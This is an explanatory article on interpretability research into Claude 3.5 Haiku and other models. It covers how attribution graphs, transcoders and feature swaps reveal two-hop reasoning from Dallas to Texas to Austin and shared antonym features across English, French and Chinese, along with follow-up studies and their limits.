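# Emmanuel Ameisen's findings on two-step reasoning and shared language features in Claude

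## How did the researchers trace the steps from Dallas to Austin?

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers on what happens inside a language model between reading a text and producing the next word. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. When given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The researchers found that it represents Texas internally before it produces this answer, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. They also found that the model uses largely the same concepts to produce an antonym whether the request is in English, French or Chinese.

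Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher at Anthropic, was a core contributor to both papers, which have the same 27 authors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and lists Ameisen first among its eight core contributors. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a series of case studies, including the Dallas question and the multilingual one. Jack Lindsey was the lead contributor to those case studies, and Ameisen was one of seven core contributors.

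The Dallas question is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts in sequence, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas, the unstated answer to the first hop, is the intermediate entity. The model could also reach the answer by a shortcut, which is a direct link from the question's words to the answer. For example, it may have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data. Both routes end in "Austin", so the researchers had to examine the computation itself to tell which one the model used.

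### Tokens, layers and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for such models. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. In the Dallas prompt, they have to carry information about "Dallas" and "capital" forward to the final word, "is", where the model computes what comes next. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within a single position, using many simple units called neurons. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces the next token. The model reaches "Austin" without first writing that Dallas is in Texas, so any intermediate step has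 to happen inside the forward pass.

That step is hard to find by recording which neurons are active. Lindsey and colleagues explain that neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron performs many seemingly unrelated functions, so its activity on "Dallas" is hard to interpret. Superposition is thought to be part of the cause. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

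The researchers therefore trained a separate tool that re-expresses the work of the neurons in other units, called features. A feature is active on few inputs and often stands for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text on which it is active and checking which output tokens it makes more likely. These labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check theirs exactly in one domain, the addition of two-digit numbers, because they could run every possible input there. They found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on the text examples alone. For instance, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected that the model was adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

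### A readable stand-in for the model

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs from the same residual stream. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, which greatly simplifies the diagrams that follow.

If x is the residual stream at some layer, the activations of the features at that layer are

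a = JumpReLU(W x)

where W is a matrix of learned weights. JumpReLU is a function that leaves a number unchanged if it lies above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. To reconstruct the output of a given MLP layer, the transcoder adds up what all the features at that layer and at earlier layers write to it. Training reduces the sum of two quantities. One is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the true MLP output. The other is a sparsity penalty, which rises as more features become active. Without the penalty the transcoder could use thousands of features for every word, and nobody could read the result. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features in total, but only on the order of a hundred are active at any one token position.

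The researchers substitute these features for the MLP layers and study the resulting replacement model, an imperfect copy, in place of the original. On a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model picked the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it included only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

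For any single prompt, the researchers can correct the stand-in's errors. They run the original model on the Dallas prompt, measure the difference between what each MLP layer produced and what the features reconstructed, and add that difference back. These corrections appear in the analysis as error nodes. An error node influences later features, but it has no interpretation and no inputs, so nobody can trace where its contribution came from. The researchers also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, from the original run and hold them fixed. With these changes, the stand-in matches every activation and output of the original model on that prompt. The researchers call the result the local replacement model because the corrections and attention patterns apply to one prompt only.

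### How much one feature contributes to another

Freezing the attention patterns makes the arithmetic simple. Once they are fixed, along with the scaling factors that a transformer uses to keep its vectors in range, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear: doubling the activation of the source doubles its contribution to the target. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Each edge between two nodes carries a number:

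contribution of source to target = activation of source × weight from source to target

The weight covers every direct route between the two features, whether it runs along the residual stream alone or through the frozen attention layers. Routes that pass through a third feature appear in the graph as separate edges. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges leading into it, and the feature becomes active if this sum exceeds its threshold.

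Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature promoting the output "Austin" becomes active only when its total input exceeds 1.5. A Texas feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the Austin feature contributes 1.2. A feature that promotes the names of capitals, with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, contributes 1.0. The sum is 2.2, so the Austin feature becomes active. Either contribution alone would leave it at zero, so a text about Texas oil would not activate it, and neither would a question about the capital of Ohio. Weights can also be negative, in which case an active source feature reduces the target's input.

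Because a feature's input is exactly the sum of the edges into it, a researcher can start at the output "Austin", find the features that contributed most to it, and then do the same for each of those features. The complete graph is far too big for this, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps only the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but loses roughly a fifth of the behaviour that the full graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

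A graph for a single prompt contains only features that are active on that prompt, which avoids much of the trouble with drawing one map of the weights between features for every prompt. Many of the weights in such a map would be misleading. All the features write to and read from the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two features can have a large weight between them without ever working together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recall that many of these links in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active at the same time.

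### The graph for the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues made the Dallas graph easier to read by sorting its features by hand into supernodes, which are groups of features with related meanings and similar roles. Five supernodes make up the steps leading to Austin.

The "Dallas" supernode contains features for the name of the city. The "Texas" supernode contains features related to the state, including one that responds to text about Texan law and government. The researchers grouped this feature with the others because only its connection to Texas matters for this question. The "capital" supernode contains features for the word "capital" and the idea of a capital city. The remaining groups consist of output features, which are easiest to understand from the tokens they promote. Features in the "say a capital" supernode raise the probability of the names of capitals in general, and those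 in the "say Austin" supernode raise the probability of "Austin".

The graph has two parallel paths of computation. In one, Dallas features promote Texas features, which is the first hop. In the other, the capital features promote the "say a capital" features, which favour the right type of answer but no particular city. Much as in the invented sum above, the Texas and "say a capital" features both promote the "say Austin" features, which in turn promote the output "Austin". The Texas and "say a capital" features also have edges directly to the output.

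Some edges also form a shortcut from the Dallas features to the Austin features, bypassing Texas. These edges are positive, so they push towards the same answer as the two-hop route. Lindsey and colleagues liken this arrangement to the "coherent feedforward loop", a common pattern in biological networks in which one element influences another both directly and through a third. They report similar parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated. Reasoning and memorisation therefore coexist for this prompt, at least in the replacement model.

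The researchers also found a feature in the late layers that does not fit this simple account. It is active specifically where "Austin" is the likely next word, but it makes "Austin" less likely. They found a similar feature for "rabbit" in a different case study. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence in its output, but they are unsure of their exact role and do not know why they are so common.

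### Why the graph is only a hypothesis

The Dallas graph describes the local replacement model, which agrees with Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Dallas prompt by construction, because error nodes make up for whatever the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a curve at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. The transcoder was trained to reproduce the output of each MLP layer, but this doesn't guarantee that it uses the same mechanism as the layer.

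Researchers can test a graph by disturbing a feature and checking whether the original model reacts as the graph predicts. In general tests of this kind, Ameisen and colleagues found that the predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers after the disturbance but much worse for effects many layers later. A chain such as Dallas to Texas to Austin therefore needs its own test. Lindsey and colleagues tested this chain by suppressing groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and by replacing Texas with other places.

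Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information attention carried to the end of the Dallas prompt, but not why attention carried that information rather than something else. The researchers chose cases in which this matters little, but in other cases the graph omits the step that most needs explaining. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph linked the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Error nodes can be just as serious a problem. When the model refused a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

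Grouping features into supernodes requires human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. Some grouping is unavoidable because the transcoder tends to divide one concept among many narrow features. For example, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. For the case studies, Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They still describe their simplified diagrams as subjective and say that the diagrams lose information.

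The Dallas graph can support the claim that the model uses a two-hop route on this prompt, but it doesn't show how often the model uses one. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are chosen successes, which they call "existence proofs".

Lindsey later wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term programme of decomposing models into interpretable components towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still works on reading out intermediate steps, now also with lighter tools such as the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that this tool uses a single linear map for each layer to show which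 concepts are present partway through the model's computation.

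## Does the model use the intermediate step, Texas, to reach its answer?

If Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach "Austin", then interfering with its representation of Texas should change the answer predictably. On O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, Ameisen compared this kind of test to studying a mouse by turning off a part that seems to do a job and seeing whether the job stops.

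### Suppressing each group of features

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the supernodes (groups of features) of the Dallas graph one at a time in the original model. They held every feature in a group at a negative multiple of its original activation, which is a stronger disturbance than switching the feature off. They then recorded how active the other groups were and what the model answered.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features weakened, while the Texas features hardly changed. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with words that are not capitals.

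The changes in the features are weaker evidence than they look. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers had to choose a layer up to which to apply each change. Their technique, constrained patching, fixes the activations before that layer so that only the direct effects of the change appear there. Features in those earlier layers therefore respond exactly as the graph's direct edges predict, whatever the model would have done on its own. If the Texas features are before the chosen layer, the method guarantees that they weaken when the researchers suppress Dallas.

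After the chosen layer the model runs freely, and the predictions can fail. A mechanism missing from the graph may overwhelm the predicted effect, or a chain of effects in the graph may not exist in the model. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence because outputs are easy to interpret and unaffected by these artefacts of the method.

Researchers can also use a model's outputs to correct a feature's label. In Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, Ameisen recalled an earlier experiment in which Anthropic kept a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature on in Claude. The model brought up the bridge in every conversation, but so rapturously that the team realised the feature stood for awe at the bridge's beauty. In the Dallas experiment, non-capitals appeared when researchers suppressed "say a capital", which is evidence that this label is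 roughly right.

Suppressing Dallas does not show which route the model takes, because it weakens both the route through Texas and the shortcut. The model might stop answering "Austin" whichever one it used.

### Replacing Texas with another place

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model uses the Texas step by changing that step and leaving the Dallas features alone. They first traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The graph had the same shape, with California features in place of the Texas features and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

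Other replacements also changed the answer. Georgia features produced "Atlanta", British Columbia features produced "Victoria", and features for China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Beijing" and "Constantinople". Some of the non-U.S. replacements needed a stronger injection, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these fit less naturally into the mechanism already active on the prompt.

Replacing Texas with another state inside the model is better evidence than finding a representation of Texas there, because a model can represent something without using it. Dallas might activate Texas by association, with no effect on the answer. Replacing Texas is also better evidence than suppressing it, which can spoil the answer through general damage. Such damage would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento" when California is swapped in and "Atlanta" when Georgia is. To produce those answers,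 the later layers have to use information about the state to find the matching capital.

The swaps show that the model's answer can depend on which state it represents in the intermediate step. But the researchers chose the strength of each injection, and a strong enough one could override whatever else the model was doing, so the swaps don't measure how much the model relies on that step when it answers "Austin" without intervention.

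### A memorised shortcut, or two contributions that add up

If the model had memorised the ending of the sentence and its Texas features were idle, replacing those features would have left "Austin" in place. The swaps therefore rule out a model that uses only the shortcut, but not the mixture of both routes that appeared in the Dallas graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report the same mixture in a much smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, which uses the Texas step in addition to paths that go straight from Dallas to Austin. Their review was written by researchers from five organisations, and Ameisen wrote this part with Michael Hanna and Owen Lewis.

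The other explanation is that the model uses Texas but doesn't look up its capital. Texas features may make many Texan words more likely, including "Houston" and "Austin", while the "capital" features make the names of capitals more likely. "Austin" would then be the top answer because both sets of features make it more likely. The suppression results fit this explanation, since suppressing one set leaves words that the other makes more likely. The swaps also fit, because "Sacramento" is both Californian and a capital.

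On this account, the model still has to infer Texas from Dallas and use it, so the intermediate step is real. The second hop is in doubt because it would be a sum of two associations. A threshold in the "say Austin" features would make this hop more selective, but neither the suppression tests nor the swaps can distinguish a threshold from a plain sum. Later experiments with other tools address this question.

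### The spider and the ant

In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper, with Ameisen among its authors, that repeats the swap without a transcoder. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. Its linear map for each layer is a matrix J:

J = average of (change in the final residual stream ÷ small change in the residual stream at this layer)

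The average covers a thousand prompts, and the current token position and all later ones. Multiplying a residual stream vector by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to score its output words, gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model output, now or later. An older tool, the logit lens, omits J and works poorly in early layers.

The Jacobian lens also assigns each word a direction in the residual stream, and researchers can edit a model along these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component with an ant component and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

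They then tried 50 two-hop prompts, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate entity. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's first choice became the answer that fitted the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a related experiment, swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, leaving little to swap, so the failures here need not mean that the model took a shortcut.

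The swap might have worked only because the spider direction already contains some of the direction for 8. In that case, swapping the intermediate entity and swapping the answer itself would take effect at the same depth. The researchers compared the two swaps at different depths and found that the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier (median), so the model uses the intermediate entity before it has computed the answer. This counts against the simplest additive account, in which the direction for "Texas" already contains part of the direction for "Austin".

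An arithmetic example is even harder to explain by added associations. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49 in a single forward pass. The lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top at successively later layers, and patching experiments confirmed that order. The number 21 has no special association with 49 that could explain the answer without the intermediate steps. Arithmetic may work differently from recalling facts about states, however.

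### Where in the sentence the model uses Texas

The closest repeat of the Dallas experiment used Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave it 46 prompts about the capitals of U.S. states and 51 about the capitals of countries, each naming a city in the state or country. It answered 25 of the state prompts and 30 of the country prompts correctly. In most of its errors, it gave the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich, or it repeated the city.

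The researchers edited only the prompts that the model had answered correctly. For a vector h in the residual stream, they replaced Texas with California as follows:

new h = h − (h·t) t + s |h·t| c

Here t and c are the unit-length Jacobian-lens directions for "Texas" and "California", and h·t measures how much of the Texas direction h contains. The edit removes that amount and adds s times as much of the California direction. The main tests used s = 4.

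When this edit changed the state at the city token, "Dallas", the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The equivalent edit for countries worked in 98% of pairs, and random edits never worked. Changing the city itself along the lens directions, for example from Dallas to Oakland, worked less often, in 65% of U.S. pairs and 85% of world pairs. If the model looked up the capital directly from the city's name, changing the city should work at least as often as changing the state.

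The same edit usually failed at the last token, "is". The lens also finds "Texas" there from layer 23 onwards, but swapping it gave the right new capital in at most 8% of U.S. pairs and 22% of world pairs. On the Dallas prompt, the model answered "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the state as represented at the city token, and does not use the copy at the last token for this. The result is also evidence against the additive account. If a push towards California and a push towards capitals simply added up at the last token, the model should have answered "Sacramento". This evidence is not decisive, because in late layers the lens direction for a word increasingly just makes the model say that word.

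The world-city prompts show that a reading can mislead without an edit to check it. Swapping the country at the city token redirected nearly every answer. Yet in 77% of these prompts, the capital became readable at the last token in the same layer as the country or an earlier one, as one would expect if the model had memorised a link between city and capital. Two 2024 papers, by Yang and colleagues and by Biran and colleagues, had already used readings of this kind to argue that models resolve two-hop questions internally.

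A larger experiment on another model found the same split between the two positions. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of a given city's country, using 1,038 cities that the model knew. He compared the average internal states for cities in 25 countries to find the 24 dimensions that encode the country. He removed anything in these dimensions that only encoded the city's name, then replaced their contents with those from a city in another country.

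Replacing only the part of the state that encodes the country at the city token changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, close to the 85% from replacing the entire state. Replacing only the part that encodes the city's name never changed the answer, and the answer also stayed the same when both cities were in the same country. These controls make it hard to attribute the effect to a direct link from the city's name to the capital. At the last token, a simple readout identified the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the part that encodes the country there changed no answers. Replacing the entire state at those layers had no effect either, so the model was not yet using anything stored at that position.

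### The same groups among ordinary neurons

The features in the original Dallas graph come from a transcoder, so some of the graph's structure might come from the transcoder rather than the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this risk by tracing the same task through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals in the style of the Dallas prompt. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with a large influence on the output. They picked 23 neurons from this set that had especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

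Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. This tests the middle step more directly than suppressing the Dallas neurons, because it leaves those neurons alone. Changing the activation of each of the other groups except "state" also changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label. Across the 50 questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

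The match with Claude is striking because both the model and the units of analysis differ. But the two results are not entirely independent, since the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found. Some of the neurons are also less specific than their group names. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas.

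### Questions with more than two hops

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models generally resolve each hop in turn, with earlier facts in earlier layers, as the Dallas result might suggest. They gave GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B questions of two, three and four hops. To find the earliest layer at which each entity in the chain became readable, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal state from one prompt into a second prompt and reads what the model then writes.

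On four-hop questions, the entities no longer became readable in order. In Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject's token only at layer 5.6. If the model computed each entity from the one before it, the last entity could not be ready first. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers instead recall many related facts at once, including facts needed for later hops, and that deeper attention layers select the answer from them. In their tests, these early signals influenced the answer more in the weaker model and on questions with more hops.

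They found no such inversion in two-hop questions, so their result does not contradict the account of the Dallas prompt, but it is evidence against extending that account to longer chains. However, part of their evidence concerns only what is readable, and Gemma's answers about world cities depended on the country even when the capital was readable as early as the country.

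## Do English, French and Chinese prompts use the same concept features?

The Dallas prompt and its variants were all in English. In another case study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same question in three languages and compared the attribution graphs:

- English: The opposite of "small" is "
- French: Le contraire de "petit" est "
- Chinese: "小"的反义词是"

Each prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer. The model completes the French prompt with "grand", the Chinese prompt with the Chinese word for "big", and the English prompt with "large" or "big" (the paper gives both).

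A model could find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese with a separate circuit for each language. It could also translate the question into English, find the opposite and translate the answer back. Or it could use features for smallness and oppositeness that belong to no particular language. The Claude experiments are strong evidence against separate circuits, but it is harder to tell language-neutral features from a hidden translation into English.

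### Shared and language-specific parts

Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an operation (find the antonym), an operand (small) and an output language. The features for the operation and the operand are multilingual, meaning they are active for the same concept in several languages. Features for smallness activate at the word "small", "petit" or "小". Antonym features activate in the middle layers at the final token, just before the model predicts an opposite. Together, the smallness and antonym features activate multilingual "say large" features.

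A parallel path determines the output language. In the first few layers at the final token, some features respond to cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text or the beginning of a French document. These activate "say large in French" features, which favour "grand" over the words for "large" in other languages. English and Chinese have their own versions of these features.

The words for "opposite" also start out as language-specific features. "Contraire" reaches the model as two tokens, "contr" and "aire", which the model has to combine before the multilingual features become active.

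The multilingual groups in the graphs contain 27 features, 20 of which are active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 appear in all three pruned graphs, which keep just the features with the most influence on the answer. The model therefore represents largely the same concepts in each language, but the most influential features vary considerably. Some of this variation may arise because the transcoder splits concepts, so that different features do the same job in French and in Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generalisation they detect as a lower bound. However, they had already labelled these groups multilingual, so 20 out of 27 does not estimate how much of the whole computation the languages share.

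Three other sets of translated prompts, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold, give a rough idea of that. For each set, the researchers picked out important features that were active in every language, such as "Peru", "capitals" and "say Lima". These made up only 0.8–2.6% of the nodes in a graph, but 10–58% of the paths ran through them. The shared features are therefore involved in far more of the computation than their number suggests, although at the low end 90% of the paths bypass them.

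### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the operation, the operand and the language one at a time in the original model. To change the operation, they suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features from the English prompt 'A synonym of "small" is "'. To change the operand, they replaced the smallness features with heat features from an English prompt about "hot". To change the language, they replaced the early language-detection features with those for another language.

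| Features replaced | Answer to the English prompt | Answer to the French prompt | Answer to the Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | large | grand (big) | Chinese for "big" |
| Antonym, with synonym | little | minuscule (tiny) | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Small, with hot | cold | froid (cold) | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language detection, with another language | Chinese for "big" | big | grand (big) |

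The French answers "minuscule" and "froid" are the researchers' completions, because the model's next token was only "min" or "f".

These swaps are the strongest evidence that the languages share features, because a feature can be active in all three languages without affecting the answer in each. When synonym features from an English prompt were swapped into the French prompt, the model gave a French synonym. If the French prompt used a separate antonym circuit, the swap should have done nothing, spoiled the answer or produced an English word. The later layers must therefore use these features in much the same way on French and English prompts, with the choice of language handled separately.

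The operand swap needed only mild changes. The researchers set the smallness features to −0.5 times their original activation and the heat features to 1.5 times theirs. The operation swap used much larger changes, −5 times for the antonym features and 6 times for the synonym features, a strength that Lindsey and colleagues call unnatural. However, the synonym features began to change the answer at about 4 times their normal activation in all three languages, so the English features needed no extra strength in French or Chinese, unlike some of the non-U.S. replacements for Texas.

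The swaps do not rule out the possibility that the model translates into English internally. If it found the opposite in English and translated the answer at the end, English features would work on French and Chinese prompts too. A stricter test would insert the synonym and heat features from a French or Chinese prompt into the English one.

### The same task in Llama

Arora and colleagues also repeated the antonym study in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used 54 prompts, asking for the opposites of six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in nine languages. They measured how well each neuron's estimated influence on the answer separated prompts with some property, such as being in Arabic or asking about "hot", from the rest.

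Hundreds of neurons strongly tracked the language, and tens tracked either the word or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. Word neurons were in the early and middle layers, and scale neurons were only in the middle layers. Language neurons appeared throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers. One neuron's description covered both the German "kalter" and the Spanish "fria", two words for "cold".

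This broadly matches the division in Claude between shared concepts and language-specific output. But there are only six prompts per language, so some neurons could score well by chance. The scores are also only estimates of influence, whereas the Claude experiments tested influence with swaps. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for the antonym relation across all prompts, although they had found one for state capitals. No single neuron controlled the output language either. Llama may spread the antonym relation over several neurons, which a transcoder could combine into one feature.

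### How "small" becomes "large"

The Claude graphs had edges from "small" features to "large" features, but did not show how the antonym features caused this central step. The synonym swap shows that the operation features affect the answer, but not how. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the antonym features seem to act by changing where the attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) take information from, an effect hidden by the frozen attention patterns. They call this step a kind of "counterexample" that exposes a weakness of their method.

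Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the gap for the French prompt. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and takes more information from positions with higher scores. If q is the residual stream at the current position and k the residual stream at an earlier one, then

score = qᵀ W k

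where W is a matrix of learned weights. The researchers wrote q and k as sums of features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, plus bias and error terms. Each pair consists of one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position, so a researcher can list the pairs that did most to draw the head's attention there.

For this analysis, the researchers replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, which split the residual stream into features at every layer. Information can pass between two distant transcoder features through a huge number of chains of attention heads. With features at every layer, each edge crosses only one attention layer, so they can measure how much each head contributes to it. However, contributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so the resulting graph may depend more on the particular prompt.

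Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries out the step from "small" to "large". "Opposite" features at the current position and "adjective" features at the earlier position help direct these heads. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and instead predicted "petit" or words close to it, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. This supports the explanation that "opposite" features direct heads that change the meaning, but the researchers tested only the French prompt, so the result does not show whether the English and Chinese prompts use the same heads.

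An attention head could produce an opposite by reversing some directions in the residual stream and copying others. For example, the reversed directions would turn "north" into "south", while the copied ones would preserve the fact that both are compass directions. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes heads whose weights fit this idea. The post also reports an attempt to confirm it by manipulating the reversed directions, but the results were inconclusive.

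### Does the model think in English?

Researchers disagreed about this before the Claude study. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models use the same circuit for English and Chinese where the two languages follow the same grammatical process. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate states into output words. When they asked a model to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, no suitable word appeared in the first half of the layers, and then the English word "flower" suddenly became likely, although the task did not involve English. Lindsey and colleagues class this as an intermediate position, in which representations are multilingual but most closely aligned with English.

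In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argued that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English. They had four open models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words such as articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama and Aya.

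Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to their internal states. To steer towards love, for example, one can subtract the state for "hate" from the state for "love" and add the difference. Vectors made from English text generally worked better than vectors made from text in the language the model was writing in. They argue that the source language should make little difference in a fully language-neutral space.

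Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features, especially in its middle layers, but that English is its default output. They inferred the English default partly from the multilingual "say large" features, which often have stronger direct effects on "large" or "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. Those words depend more on the additional "say large in French" or "say large in Chinese" features.

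The English quotation-mark features have a weak and mixed direct effect on "say large in English". They work mainly by double inhibition, suppressing features that would otherwise suppress the English word. For example, the feature that one of them suppresses most strongly promotes words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and makes them less likely in other languages, especially English.

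This evidence comes from connections in the graphs for one pair of words. A direct test would remove the French cues without adding cues for another language and check whether the model answers in English. The language swaps always added a new language, so they do not show whether the model would do this.

An English default in the output could explain much of what the logit lens shows. A language-neutral "flower" feature would look English through the lens if its strongest direct connection were to the English word. The default explains less well why English steering vectors worked best, but that may be because the models form clearer concepts from English, which dominates most training data.

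Another experiment by Schut and colleagues fits the account of Claude well. They mixed a model's internal states for the same question about a capital city in two languages, such as English and Dutch. The model generally still answered correctly. Only the language of the answer changed, and it tended to be English. This suggests that the fact and the language are at least partly separable.

Lindsey and colleagues proposed that English is the default output of a multilingual representation. Later papers have not always distinguished this from the stronger claim that models think in English. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, cites Lindsey and colleagues among the evidence that models often use English as their default internal representation.

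*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) offers new evidence for an English-centred process. In R1-Qwen-32B, the internal states for languages with plenty of training data were closer to those for English than were the states for other languages. However, the comparison used English as its only reference point, so the same result could arise if well-represented languages were all close to one another in a common space without English at its centre. The paper also notes that its results agree with earlier findings of a largely language-independent space in the middle layers.

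The training data probably affects how strong the English default is. Of the four models that Schut and colleagues studied, Aya was trained on the most languages and relied least on English. But the mix of languages did not explain the difference between Mixtral and Llama. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models trained on different proportions of English, and suggests that models can share features across languages without mostly English training data. A model could therefore share features without having English as its default. Lindsey and colleagues left open whether a model trained evenly on many languages would have a default language at all.

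Shared features also do not guarantee equal performance. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that a model can answer a multi-step question in English but fail on the same question in another language. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes such failures to tokenization. Words in languages other than English are more often split into several tokens, and the resulting signal can be too weak to reliably activate the shared circuits in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku overcame this problem with "contraire", but a common word in a short French prompt is an easy case.

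## Do larger models share more features across languages?

Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features across languages than a smaller model does, and conclude that sharing increases with scale. A comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend, and later work on open models has found only mixed support for it.

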